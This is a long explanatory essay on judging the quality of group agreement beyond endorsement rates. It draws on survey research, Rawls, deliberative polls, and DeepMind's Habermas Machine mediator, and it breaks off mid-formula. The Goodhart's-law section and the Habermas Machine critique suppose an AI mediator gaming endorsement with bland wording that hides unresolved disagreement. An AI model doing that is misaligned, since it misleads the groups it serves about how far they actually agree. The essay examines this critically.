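# Measuring the quality of agreement beyond endorsement rates

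## What an endorsement rate records and what it leaves out

An endorsement rate is the share of a group that says it accepts a given statement when asked once. Opinion polls, committees and public consultations all report it. The rate is inexpensive to collect and easy to compare across groups, which largely explains why people treat it as the measure of agreement. But agreement means that people hold the same position on a question, and an endorsement is one piece of evidence for that, gathered on one day. The quality of the agreement is a separate question. To judge it, researchers look for a marker, meaning a measurable feature of an agreement, other than its endorsement rate, that they take as a sign of its quality.

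In an invented example, two groups of 100 people, Alder and Birch, meet to discuss whether their town should close its high street to cars at weekends. In each group, 50 people accept the idea at the start and 80 accept it by the end of the evening.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the closure before the discussion | 50 | 50 |
| Accept it straight after | 80 | 80 |
| Of those 80, still accept it after hearing the case against | 72 | 45 |
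| Of those 80, can give a reason of their own | 65 | 15 |
| Reject it at the end of the evening | 20 | 2 |
| Accept it a year later | 74 | 56 |

Both groups have an endorsement rate of 80%. Both also went through the same convergence, meaning movement of people's views toward one another over time, whatever caused it. (A good argument can cause convergence. So can a chairman whom nobody wants to annoy.)

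Durability is how much of an agreement remains when the same people answer again later. A common measure is the retention share, which is the effect at the later retest divided by the effect straight after the discussion. The discussion added 30 supporters in each group. A year later, Alder has kept 24 of the 30, a retention share of 80%, and Birch has kept 6, or 20%. Comparing Birch's 56 supporters with the 80 it had after the discussion would make the effect look more durable than it was, because Birch started with 50.

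Counter-persuasion means presenting the case against a position to people who have just accepted it. Here, after the shopkeepers explain what they expect to lose, Alder's majority shrinks by 8 and Birch's by 35.

Stated reasons are another marker. In Alder, 65 people can say why they favour the closure, and their reasons vary. Most of the Birch majority repeat a line from the leaflet on their chairs. Even a fluent reason may be confabulated, meaning that the person sincerely gives it although it did not cause their choice or view.

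The last marker is surviving dissent. The dissent rate, the share of a group that still rejects the group's conclusion at the end, is 20% in Alder and 2% in Birch, and here the lower figure is the worse sign. Alder's 20 opponents wrote a minority report, a recorded statement of their reasons for rejecting the group's conclusion. In Birch, 18 people stopped answering once the chairman declared the matter settled. Elsewhere, a low dissent rate might mean that someone had addressed the objections, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it came about.

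### Answers from people who have no opinion

Unlike Alder and Birch, most people who answer a survey have not spent an evening on the question, and some have no view to report.

The classic evidence comes from a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years apart, when ten would have done so by chance. He concluded that many of the answers were "nonattitudes", given by people who had no position but wanted to oblige the interviewer or hide their ignorance.

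*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, gives Converse's reasons for doubting that people whose answers changed had changed their minds. The totals on each side barely moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel conversions in the other almost exactly. Answers from 1956 also predicted answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted answers in 1958, but if people were gradually changing their minds, the predictions should have been worse over the longer period. Converse proposed instead a "black-and-white" model in which people either hold a fixed view or answer at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first two waves must be guessing, so that person's second answer should carry no information about the third. On a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the fit was nearly perfect.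 On the other questions it was close, and Converse attributed the gap to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

Suppose that 30 people in 100 hold a fixed view and the other 70 answer by tossing a coin. At the second interview, the 30 repeat their answers, and so do about 35 of the 70 by chance. That gives about 65 consistent answers, which is Converse's thirteen in twenty, and more than half of them come from people with no view. In the first poll, each side would have received about 35 of these meaningless endorsements. The totals would look steady at the second interview because about as many coin-tossers switch in one direction as in the other. A stable endorsement rate therefore does not establish that individual views are durable. Researchers have to follow the same people to test that, and even then some people with no view will repeat their answers by chance.

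Many people thought Converse was wrong to blame the respondents. Christopher Achen reanalysed the panel data and attributed the error to the questions. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that people's attitudes are stable while their answers vary around them, and Robert Erikson's reanalysis rejected the black-and-white model, at least in its literal form. Smith thought that both sides made too sharp a distinction. People with a weak or muddled leaning, and people who form an honest view on the spot, fall between those who have no idea what the question refers to and those with a settled position.

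That seems right, but it matters less here, since on either account a single recorded answer is a poor guide to what the same person will say next time. Both camps also agreed that real changes of mind were rare. A later analysis, *quantifying change*, supports this. Across 609 questions from seven panel surveys in five countries, systematic change within persons accounted for only a small part of the variation in answers.

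The way a question is asked also affects the results. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser offered respondents an explicit "don't know" option, the share choosing it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. A similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large recurring survey of American adults, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7% without the explicit option and 22.4% with it.

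People can also have an opinion on a subject without knowing basic facts about it. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Among those who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew the country didn't have one, compared with 85% of those who called it unimportant.

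### The Mushiness Index

Pollsters knew about this problem from the inside. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, complained that a reader who sees 70% in two polls cannot tell which 70% consists of firm views and which would collapse under a little pressure. His example was President Clinton's health care plan. Some 17 polls put support at 71% on average. Once people began to take in that the plan had costs and might affect the quality of care, support fell to 34%. (It would be a mistake to treat 34% as the true figure that had been hiding behind the 71%. Raising only the drawbacks pushes people in one direction, and the plan's defenders would have wanted equal time.)

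His firm had built a tool for the purpose two decades earlier. A column in MediaPost by a later head of the firm describes a two-year project in the early 1980s, which *Time* magazine paid for and which produced the Mushiness Index: four extra questions that separate firm opinion on an issue from mushy opinion. *Time* planned to give its readers a visual signal of the difference. The research group Faunalytics, which serves animal advocates, lists the four questions in *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion*. They ask

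- how far the respondent feels personally affected by the issue,
- whether the respondent feels sufficiently informed about it,
- how often the respondent discusses it with family and friends,
- how firm the respondent's position is.

The firm gave the results away, and Yankelovich hoped that other pollsters would adopt the index as standard practice. Branding Strategy Insider's *The Formula For Scrutinizing Brand Survey Data* reports that they did not. Cost may explain much of this, since the index adds forty questions to a poll on ten issues and gives the pollster a caution about the headline result in return.

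Smith (1982), in *Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions*, tested whether asking people about their own opinions works, drawing partly on the index. The 1982 General Social Survey asked Americans about abortion and about the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. It then asked how important each issue was to them, how much information they had and how likely they were to change their minds. People with real attitudes on two related issues should show some connection between them, and people who answer at random should not. The results mostly fit this expectation. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the two attitudes were associated at 0.43 to 0.48 among people who scored low on none of the three follow-up questions, and at about zero among those who scored low on two. But the association was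 0.22 among people who scored low on all three, which Smith could explain only as a quirk of the data or of the way some people answer surveys.

When asked how important the issue was, opponents of the amendment tended to rate it as unimportant, though nothing else in their answers suggested apathy or ignorance. Smith suspected that they were using the question to repeat that they disliked the amendment. Such questions record what people feel or want to convey about their opinions. The index measures whether respondents feel informed. Judging by the budget poll, that may have little to do with whether they are informed.

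A more expensive remedy is to help people form an opinion before recording it. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in 1988, researchers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and then survey them again. The result estimates what the public would think under better conditions. But it is still an endorsement rate, and everything the table shows about Birch could also be true of a deliberative poll's result.

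### Truces and shared principles

So far we have assumed that an agreement that lasts and that people hold for reasons is better than mere assent. The philosopher John Rawls makes the best-known case for this assumption in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). He asks how a democracy could hold together when its citizens permanently disagree about religion and the purpose of life, and his answer depends on a contrast between two ways of agreeing to the same terms.

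A *modus vivendi* is a truce, like a treaty between rival states that each keeps only as long as it has nothing to gain by breaking it. Rawls's historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and repress heresy. Where they accepted toleration, they did so because neither side could win, and either would have abandoned it once dominant.

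In an overlapping consensus the parties also start from different places, but each finds support for the shared principles within its own outlook. Rawls imagines citizens with three different views: a religious faith whose doctrine leads to toleration, a liberal moral philosophy like that of Kant or Mill, and a view that rests on no wider doctrine and takes the political values to be sufficient in themselves. All three affirm the same conception of justice on moral grounds. The test is whether each party would still keep to the terms if its side came to dominate.

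People who endorse a statement for different reasons can agree just as fully as people who share the same reasons, and on Rawls's account a lasting agreement in a divided society has to work this way. It would count against the agreement if its supporters had no reason for it beyond present convenience. Durability alone does not rule this out, because a truce can last a century if the balance of power does, and annual polls would show steady support until war broke out. A retest can distinguish a truce from an agreement that people support for more than convenience only if something that was holding the truce in place has changed in between. Asking people for their reasons might distinguish the two sooner, provided that they give their real ones.

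Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a constitutional democracy, so applying his contrast between a truce and real agreement to any statement a group might endorse is an analogy. For many purposes a truce is enough, as when neighbours stop fighting over a hedge because the lawyers cost too much. Problems arise when someone mistakes the truce for real agreement and makes plans that depend on it.

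### Goodhart's law and the cheapest way

If durability, resistance to counter-persuasion, stated reasons and surviving dissent tell us something that the endorsement rate misses, the obvious next step is to reward whoever produces agreements that score well on them. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking its object once someone makes it a target. The two may rise and fall together at first because the same causes drive both, but a reward leads people to look for causes that drive only the measure. Raising a measure without improving the thing behind it is called gaming.

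An AI mediator turns a group's separate opinions into a common statement for the group to judge. If it picks statements by how much endorsement they are likely to win, as the Habermas Machine does, it could end up gaming the endorsement rate without anyone planning it, by producing wording that everyone likes but that doesn't settle their disagreements.

The practical test for any marker is therefore whether the easiest way to increase it also improves the agreement.

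The endorsement rate is easy to raise without persuading anyone, for example by no longer offering "don't know" as an answer. In the 1978 experiment, removing that option would have moved nearly 18 in every 100 people into the group with an opinion. If half of them had endorsed the statement, the rate would have risen by about 9 points. The Mushiness Index's question about information is almost as easy to inflate, since a leaflet assuring readers that they now have the key facts would probably raise the score whether or not it contained those facts. A quiz on the facts would be harder to inflate. Unless the answers are leaked, the easiest way to raise quiz scores is to teach people the material, which also leaves them better placed to agree or disagree about it.

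Which method takes the least effort, however, depends on who is using it. A town clerk would need weeks of evenings and a lot of patience to prepare Birch's 80 supporters to answer every objection from the shopkeepers. A system that can hold 80 private conversations at once would need neither, and it could supply the answers without anyone having weighed the objections.

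## The Habermas Machine: group statements chosen for endorsement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built an AI mediator that holds private exchanges of this kind, though with groups of about five people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) called it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. They trained it to produce the statement that a group would endorse most strongly. Endorsement is therefore both the system's target and one of the main measures of its success, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

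### From five opinions to one statement

The participants met online and never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they had five minutes to write a private opinion. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a justification. The rest of the round went as follows:

1. A language model takes in the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
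2. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs these steps several times, so that the group has several winners to look at.
4. The members rate how strongly they endorse each of these statements and how good its argument is, and then rank them. The same voting rule picks one statement from the real rankings.
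5. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
6. The system writes and selects new statements in the same way, this time with the critiques as well, and the members rate and rank them.
7. In a final vote, the members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The reward model learned mainly from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs. For each person, it gives every statement a score *r*, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one statement to the other:

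P(prefers *i* to *j*) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

The score is an estimate of how much a person will agree with a statement. If two statements score 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The score does not depend on whether the person would still agree next month or could explain why they agree.

Suppose that three people are discussing whether to close the high street to cars, and that the system has written only three candidates. *Close* would ban cars every weekend, *Keep* would leave the street as it is, and *Study* would ask the town to look carefully at the options and respect everyone's needs. The reward model predicts these rankings:

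| | Asha | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Close | Keep | Study |
| Second | Study | Study | Close |
| Third | Keep | Close | Keep |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the candidates in pairs. Ben and Carol prefer *Study* to *Close*, and Asha and Carol prefer it to *Keep*, so *Study* beats each by two to one. It therefore wins, since a candidate that beats every rival always wins under this method.

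Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, because the preferences run in a circle. Suppose that in a group of seven, five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. The method scores a chain of wins by the number of people behind its weakest win. The chain from A to C through B scores five, while C's direct win over A scores four, so A wins. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

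All three people might endorse *Study*, even though Asha would still want the cars gone and Ben would still want them to stay. I designed the example this way, and a real group statement could contain a substantive compromise. But the selection step can distinguish such a compromise from a statement like *Study* only by how much people like each one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a later essay by an overlapping team, reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the selection step, a simulated election, contributed most to high endorsement.

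### What the experiments found

The researchers ran the experiments in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom came from a crowdsourcing site. One experiment compared the system with human mediators. It had 439 participants in 75 groups, and one randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The odds of a higher endorsement rating were also about 36% greater for the machine's statements.

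The machine's statements averaged 126 words against 105, and people tend to like longer statements, but its lead in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people also judged its statements clearer and more informative, which is evidence against the idea that its lead comes from vagueness. The panel saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

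The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds. In the final vote, they preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. People might favour a revised statement simply because they have put more work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements that took account of the critiques with statements that ignored them. The groups still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

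The researchers asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session to find out whether their views had changed. Their index of group agreement is the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average. One member of a five-person group switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

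Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their index did not change. Exposure to other views therefore doesn't seem to explain the convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

Participants' own accounts are harder to interpret. In 60.3% of cases they reported no change in their view, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. If both figures cover the same answers, then in at least 27% of cases participants reported no change but still preferred the group's wording to their own. The group statement may have expressed their view better than they could in five minutes, or it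 may have been vague enough to fit the view they already had.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and group agreement again rose. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support rose for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero, and views on Brexit did not change.

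### The minority's share of the text

Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the rounds in the main experiments. To estimate how much each side's opinions had shaped the group statement, the researchers used a program that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put the statement at its position on the line.

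Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision then moves towards the critics' views.

Suppose "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, and that the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's 0.2. Increasing the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 then moves the statement from about 0.63 to about 0.58, slightly closer to the middle. The revision could have caused this shift by including one of the minority's reasons, dropping something the majority wanted or using vaguer language, and the measure cannot distinguish between these.

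Minorities gained weight in the group statements but tended to lose supporters. Members' own positions moved on balance towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Dissenters may have changed their minds because they felt that the group had taken them seriously and had good arguments. They may also have settled for a sentence in the statement and stopped objecting.

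To tell whether dissent survived, we would need to know how many people who began in the minority still rejected the group's conclusion at the end, and why. We can partly tell from the unanimity figures for the first cohort, where about 61% of discussions ended with at least one member still neutral or on the other side. But those figures cover views on the original question, and someone can oppose lowering the voting age while endorsing a statement that describes the disagreement fairly. The critiques are the closest thing to a minority report, but they go only to the system, which uses them to write the next draft. The engineers who set internet standards, by contrast, treat unresolved objections as evidence about the agreement itself.

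### Three markers without a measurement

Set against the four markers, the experiments look like this:

| Marker | Measured? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | No | Positions immediately before and after a session |
| Resistance to counter-persuasion | No | Private critiques, which the other members did not see |
| Stated reasons | No | Justifications that people wrote before they had seen a group statement |
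| Surviving dissent | In part | Positions before and after, and the minority's weight in the text |

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked these participants the same questions again later. The citizens' assembly offered an easy opportunity, because the same people returned in the following weeks, but each session dealt with three new questions. Retests are feasible, since researchers have repeated the questions from a deliberative poll a year later. Without a retest, we cannot calculate a retention share for the 8-point rise. The comparison with people who only read opinions makes random variation an unlikely explanation for the rise, but it doesn't show whether the change lasted until the end of the week.

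In the critique stage, members look for faults in a statement, and some presumably persuade themselves to reject it. But members who like the statement never see the objections of those who don't. They see only a revised statement that incorporates those objections and that the system predicts the group will accept. The stage therefore doesn't test whether members' support would survive other members' objections.

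### Agreement as a product

Much of the published criticism concerns the decision to aim for endorsement at all. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the machine reduces deliberation to optimising language. People who argue face to face may come to respect each other or understand what lies behind an opposing view, and the experiments did not track how participants' attitudes to one another changed. He worries that the machine finds wording that creates an illusion of consensus without addressing the underlying tensions.

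In their 2025 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation leaves little room for trust and empathy to develop, but they argue that people may be more candid when nobody is judging them. They also cite surveys from the original experiments, in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These surveys are some evidence against Sætra, but they share a weakness with the Mushiness Index, because people can feel they have learned about the other side without being able to state its case. Tessler and colleagues say it is still an empirical question whether participants need to trust each other to accept a proposal in the long term.

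Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants write opinions and evaluate texts but never have to defend a view to one another. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for a statement to match, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. He adds that Habermas himself called consensus unattainable. On this reading, people must be open to agreement to argue properly, but an argument that ends without agreement hasn't failed. Alessandro Volpe has similar doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

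Palomo Hernández also claims that the design rules out ending in disagreement. This seems too strong, because a group statement can set out what the members agree on and where they differ. But he is partly right about the procedure. The voting rule always returns a winner, even if every member dislikes all the candidates, and only the endorsement ratings would reveal their dislike.

The team replies, in part, that critics expect too much of the term "common ground". The 2025 essay uses the term to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them personally. The system's statements are proposals for people to criticise, revise and then approve or reject. If that is their purpose, endorsement is a sensible measure. A committee that needs a working draft wants to know which one its members will accept, and it may not matter whether they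 would still like it in a year.

The 2024 paper, however, also claims that groups became less divided, which is a claim about what people believe. If members accepted a statement only for the purposes of the conversation, some may have adjusted their stated positions a few minutes later for the same reason. Asking them again well after the conversation would help settle whether their beliefs had changed.

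The team also acknowledges that the system does not check facts and assumes that people give their sincere opinions. Someone who learned how it works could write a more extreme opinion than they hold to pull the statement their way. In the essay, the team warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. To avoid this, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, but there would be no obvious way to restore an objection that had dropped out of a table's statement.

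Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, concludes from the critics' objections that endorsement alone is not enough, and proposes a different target, a score that combines endorsement with coverage, diversity and erasure. Coverage and diversity reward a statement for reflecting the main clusters of opinion and the minority ones. Erasure penalizes it for leaving out important critiques. For each critique, the penalty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest clause in the statement, multiplied by the critique's importance. If a shopkeeper's complaint about deliveries has an importance of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to the closest clause, it adds 0.1 to the penalty.

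This design has no results yet. The easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to add a sentence such as "some members are worried about deliveries" without answering the worry. That sentence would still record the objection, which a statement chosen only for endorsement might not do. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents what they wrote, and would give them final approval. Winning the shopkeeper's approval would be harder than getting a good similarity score, provided the shopkeeper is still reading the statement at that stage.

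## America in One Room: asking again a year later

America in One Room was a deliberative poll held in September 2019, in which 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing national politics. Researchers asked for their opinions before and after the weekend, as Tessler and colleagues later did with the Habermas Machine's participants. They surveyed the same people three more times, the last just after the 2020 presidential election. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the weekend's effect lasted.

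NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, drew the participants at random from its national panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions but didn't attend. The participants received briefing materials that an advisory committee with mixed views had checked for balance. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with differing views. Before and after the weekend, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

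Participants in a deliberative poll give their final ratings in a confidential questionnaire, without voting or agreeing on a common statement. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this confidentiality should weaken the pressure to go along with the crowd. Any convergence shows up in the individual answers. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all, much like the people who only read one another's opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments. Some researchers now use the results of deliberative polls as a benchmark for the influence of AI systems on opinion.

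### Republicans, Democrats and refugees

There was good reason to expect the weekend to drive people further apart, because partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side uncritically and look for flaws in the other side's. The organisers hoped that balanced materials and having to explain themselves to strangers would make participants more interested in getting the answer right.

On 20 of the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, the party averages moved closer together over the weekend. On each of the 26, at least 15% of each party had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party's other members leaned toward their own party's end. Among Republicans, support for letting fewer refugees settle in the country fell from 65% to 34%, and support for continuing DACA, a programme that protects people who came to the US illegally as children, rose from 36%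 to 61%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

Democrats and Republicans can move closer together without ending up nearer the middle. Democratic opposition to the proposal on refugees rose from 58% to 75%, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. The gap didn't narrow on a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure.

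### Ten months later

The researchers repeated the policy questions in July 2020. They left these questions out of the surveys around the election, so the evidence on policy covers ten months and the evidence on voting covers a year. They tracked overall movement by converting the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The retention shares in the last column are calculated from the averages.

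| | Before | Straight after | Ten months later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The weekend moved opinion on health care by only a quarter of a point, so its high retention share is unreliable because it is a ratio of two small numbers. Opinion on immigration kept a much smaller share of its change but still ended up further from where it started. Retention shares should therefore be reported with the size of the original effect.

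Even these shares overstate the weekend's effect, because they count any change in participants over the ten months, including change that would have happened anyway. The control group provides an estimate of that change. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups over the whole period, the lasting effect on policy opinions appeared to disappear. (In CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a short summary from a Stanford research centre, Adam Fefer writes that the remaining difference was still significant compared with the control group. The article he is summarising reports a significant difference only from the participants' own starting point.) Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had faded in a similar way.

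Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines deliberative polling as a form of consultation. Its purpose is to find out what the public would recommend when the arguments are fresh, and a government can act on that recommendation even if the participants later forget why they made it. This is a fair defence of the poll, but it helps less with a policy that needs public support for a decade.

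### The difference in votes

The researchers found a much larger difference in presidential vote, where they had less reason to expect one. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants who had been to Dallas intended to vote for Joe Biden or had already done so, and 31.3% for Donald Trump. In the control group, the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%. Biden's lead was therefore 28.2 points among the participants, compared with 3.8 points in the control group.

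The evidence on turnout is weaker. Fishkin and colleagues treat people who named one of the two main candidates as intending to vote, which gives about 91% of participants and about 86% of the control group. About 5% of each group planned to stay at home or vote for someone else, so most of the difference came from the 4% of participants and 9% of the control group who answered "don't know" or preferred not to say. Among people with middling policy scores, whom the weekend seems to have affected most, participants were 6.4 percentage points more likely to intend to vote, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

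The weekend changed people's votes a year later, even though its effect on their policy opinions had gone. Fishkin and colleagues propose that this happened because the weekend made people more engaged in politics, which they call a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They also became more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, a change that was absent straight after the weekend but had appeared by the following July. Nobody had taught them these facts in Dallas, so they had presumably picked them up afterwards by paying attention.

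To test the account, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct part and a part that travels through something in between. If attending makes 20 more people in every 100 follow the campaign closely, and following it closely raises a person's chance of voting by 10 points, then this route adds 20% of 10, or 2 points, to turnout. In symbols,

total effect = c′ + a × b

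where *a* is the effect of attending on the thing in between, *b* is that thing's effect on the vote, and *c′* is whatever reaches the vote by other routes.

Closer attention to the campaign, greater confidence and better knowledge each accounted for some of the weekend's effect on whether people intended to vote, but none accounted for a significant part of its effect on the intention to vote for Biden. That effect came from the weekend's shift to the left on policy, which raised the chance of a Biden vote by about 2 points overall and about 6 points among people with middling scores. The results were similar when the researchers used people's recollections of how they had voted, and when they included only people whose votes they could verify.

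Two points is a small part of the 15-point difference in Biden's support, so most of that difference needs another explanation. One may be that the two groups differed from the start. The control group began about a third of a point more conservative on the policy score, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. Fishkin and colleagues show that these gaps stayed about the same from survey to survey, which rules out selective dropout as the explanation, but the gaps themselves could still have contributed.

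Their better answer uses a model that predicts votes from people's initial characteristics, including their opinions of both candidates. They fitted it to the control group and applied it to the participants. Its predictions were about right for most participants, but it underestimated votes for Biden among those with middling scores, especially those without a college degree. So the weekend probably changed some votes, though fewer than the raw gap suggests. They also found no difference in how harshly participants and controls with similar starting views judged the government's response to the pandemic.

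None of this makes the agreements reached in Dallas more durable, because nobody there agreed to vote for Biden, and a person can be more politically engaged while agreeing with fewer people.

### A shorter wait

Opinions lasted better after a later event on voting and elections. More than 500 people deliberated by video for a weekend or the equivalent, on an AI-assisted platform, and about three months later researchers surveyed them and a control group again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, the follow-up study, gives these percentages for the participants:

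| Position | Before | Straight after | Three months later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
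| Make each state's chief electoral officer a non-partisan professional | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |

The lab reports that all of these changes differ significantly from the control group's, but it doesn't print the control group's figures. It also chose to highlight results that had lasted, so the average across all proposals may well be lower.

A retention share depends on when researchers measure it, and the easiest way to raise it is to ask again sooner. The researchers waited three months to ask again about elections but ten months to ask again about immigration, and the participants in Dallas had gone home to a presidential campaign. These differences could explain why opinions about elections lasted better, though people may also hold on to them more firmly than to opinions about immigration.

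### The same total, different people

Overall support can hold steady while support within one party falls. In the last row of the table, support for non-partisan electoral officers is 54% after the deliberation and 54% three months later. Over those three months, it fell among Republicans from 55% to 50%, nearly back to their initial 49%, and rose among Democrats from 59% to 60%. People outside the two parties must have made up most of the difference.

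Turnover of this kind can occur inside any stable total, as it did in Converse's panel. Suppose that 100 people answer the same question twice:

| | Agree the second time | Disagree the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the first time | 70 | 15 |
| Disagree the first time | 15 | 0 |

The endorsement rate is 85% both times, although 30 people have changed sides. Seventy people agreed on both occasions, but about 72 would have done so if everyone had answered at random each time with an 85% chance of agreeing (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). Knowing someone's first answer therefore doesn't help predict whether they will agree the second time. When an endorsement rate is very high, most people will repeat their answer whether or not they mean it.

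A retention share is also a net figure. If the weekend persuades 20 people and 10 of them still agree a year later, the share is 50%. It is also 50% if all 20 change back and 10 others are persuaded by something they saw on television. Averages like those from Dallas don't show which of these happened. For that, researchers have to report whether the people persuaded that weekend still agreed a year later.

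### Careless answers and changed minds

Even when a survey follows individuals, someone whose answer changes may have changed their mind, or they may have ticked the wrong box, misread the question or not cared much. Reliability is how far people's answers reflect the views they hold on the day, and stability is how far those views stay the same from one day to another.

Two surveys cannot separate real changes in people's views from careless answers. Researchers usually summarise the match between two sets of answers with a correlation, which is 1 when the first set predicts the second perfectly and 0 when it does not help predict the second. A correlation of 0.60 could come from people whose views never changed but who answered carelessly, or from people who answered with perfect care but whose views had changed.

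In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how a third survey can settle the matter. Call the correlation between the first and second surveys r12, and so on, and call the corresponding stabilities s12 and s23. Then

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities, which leaves

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

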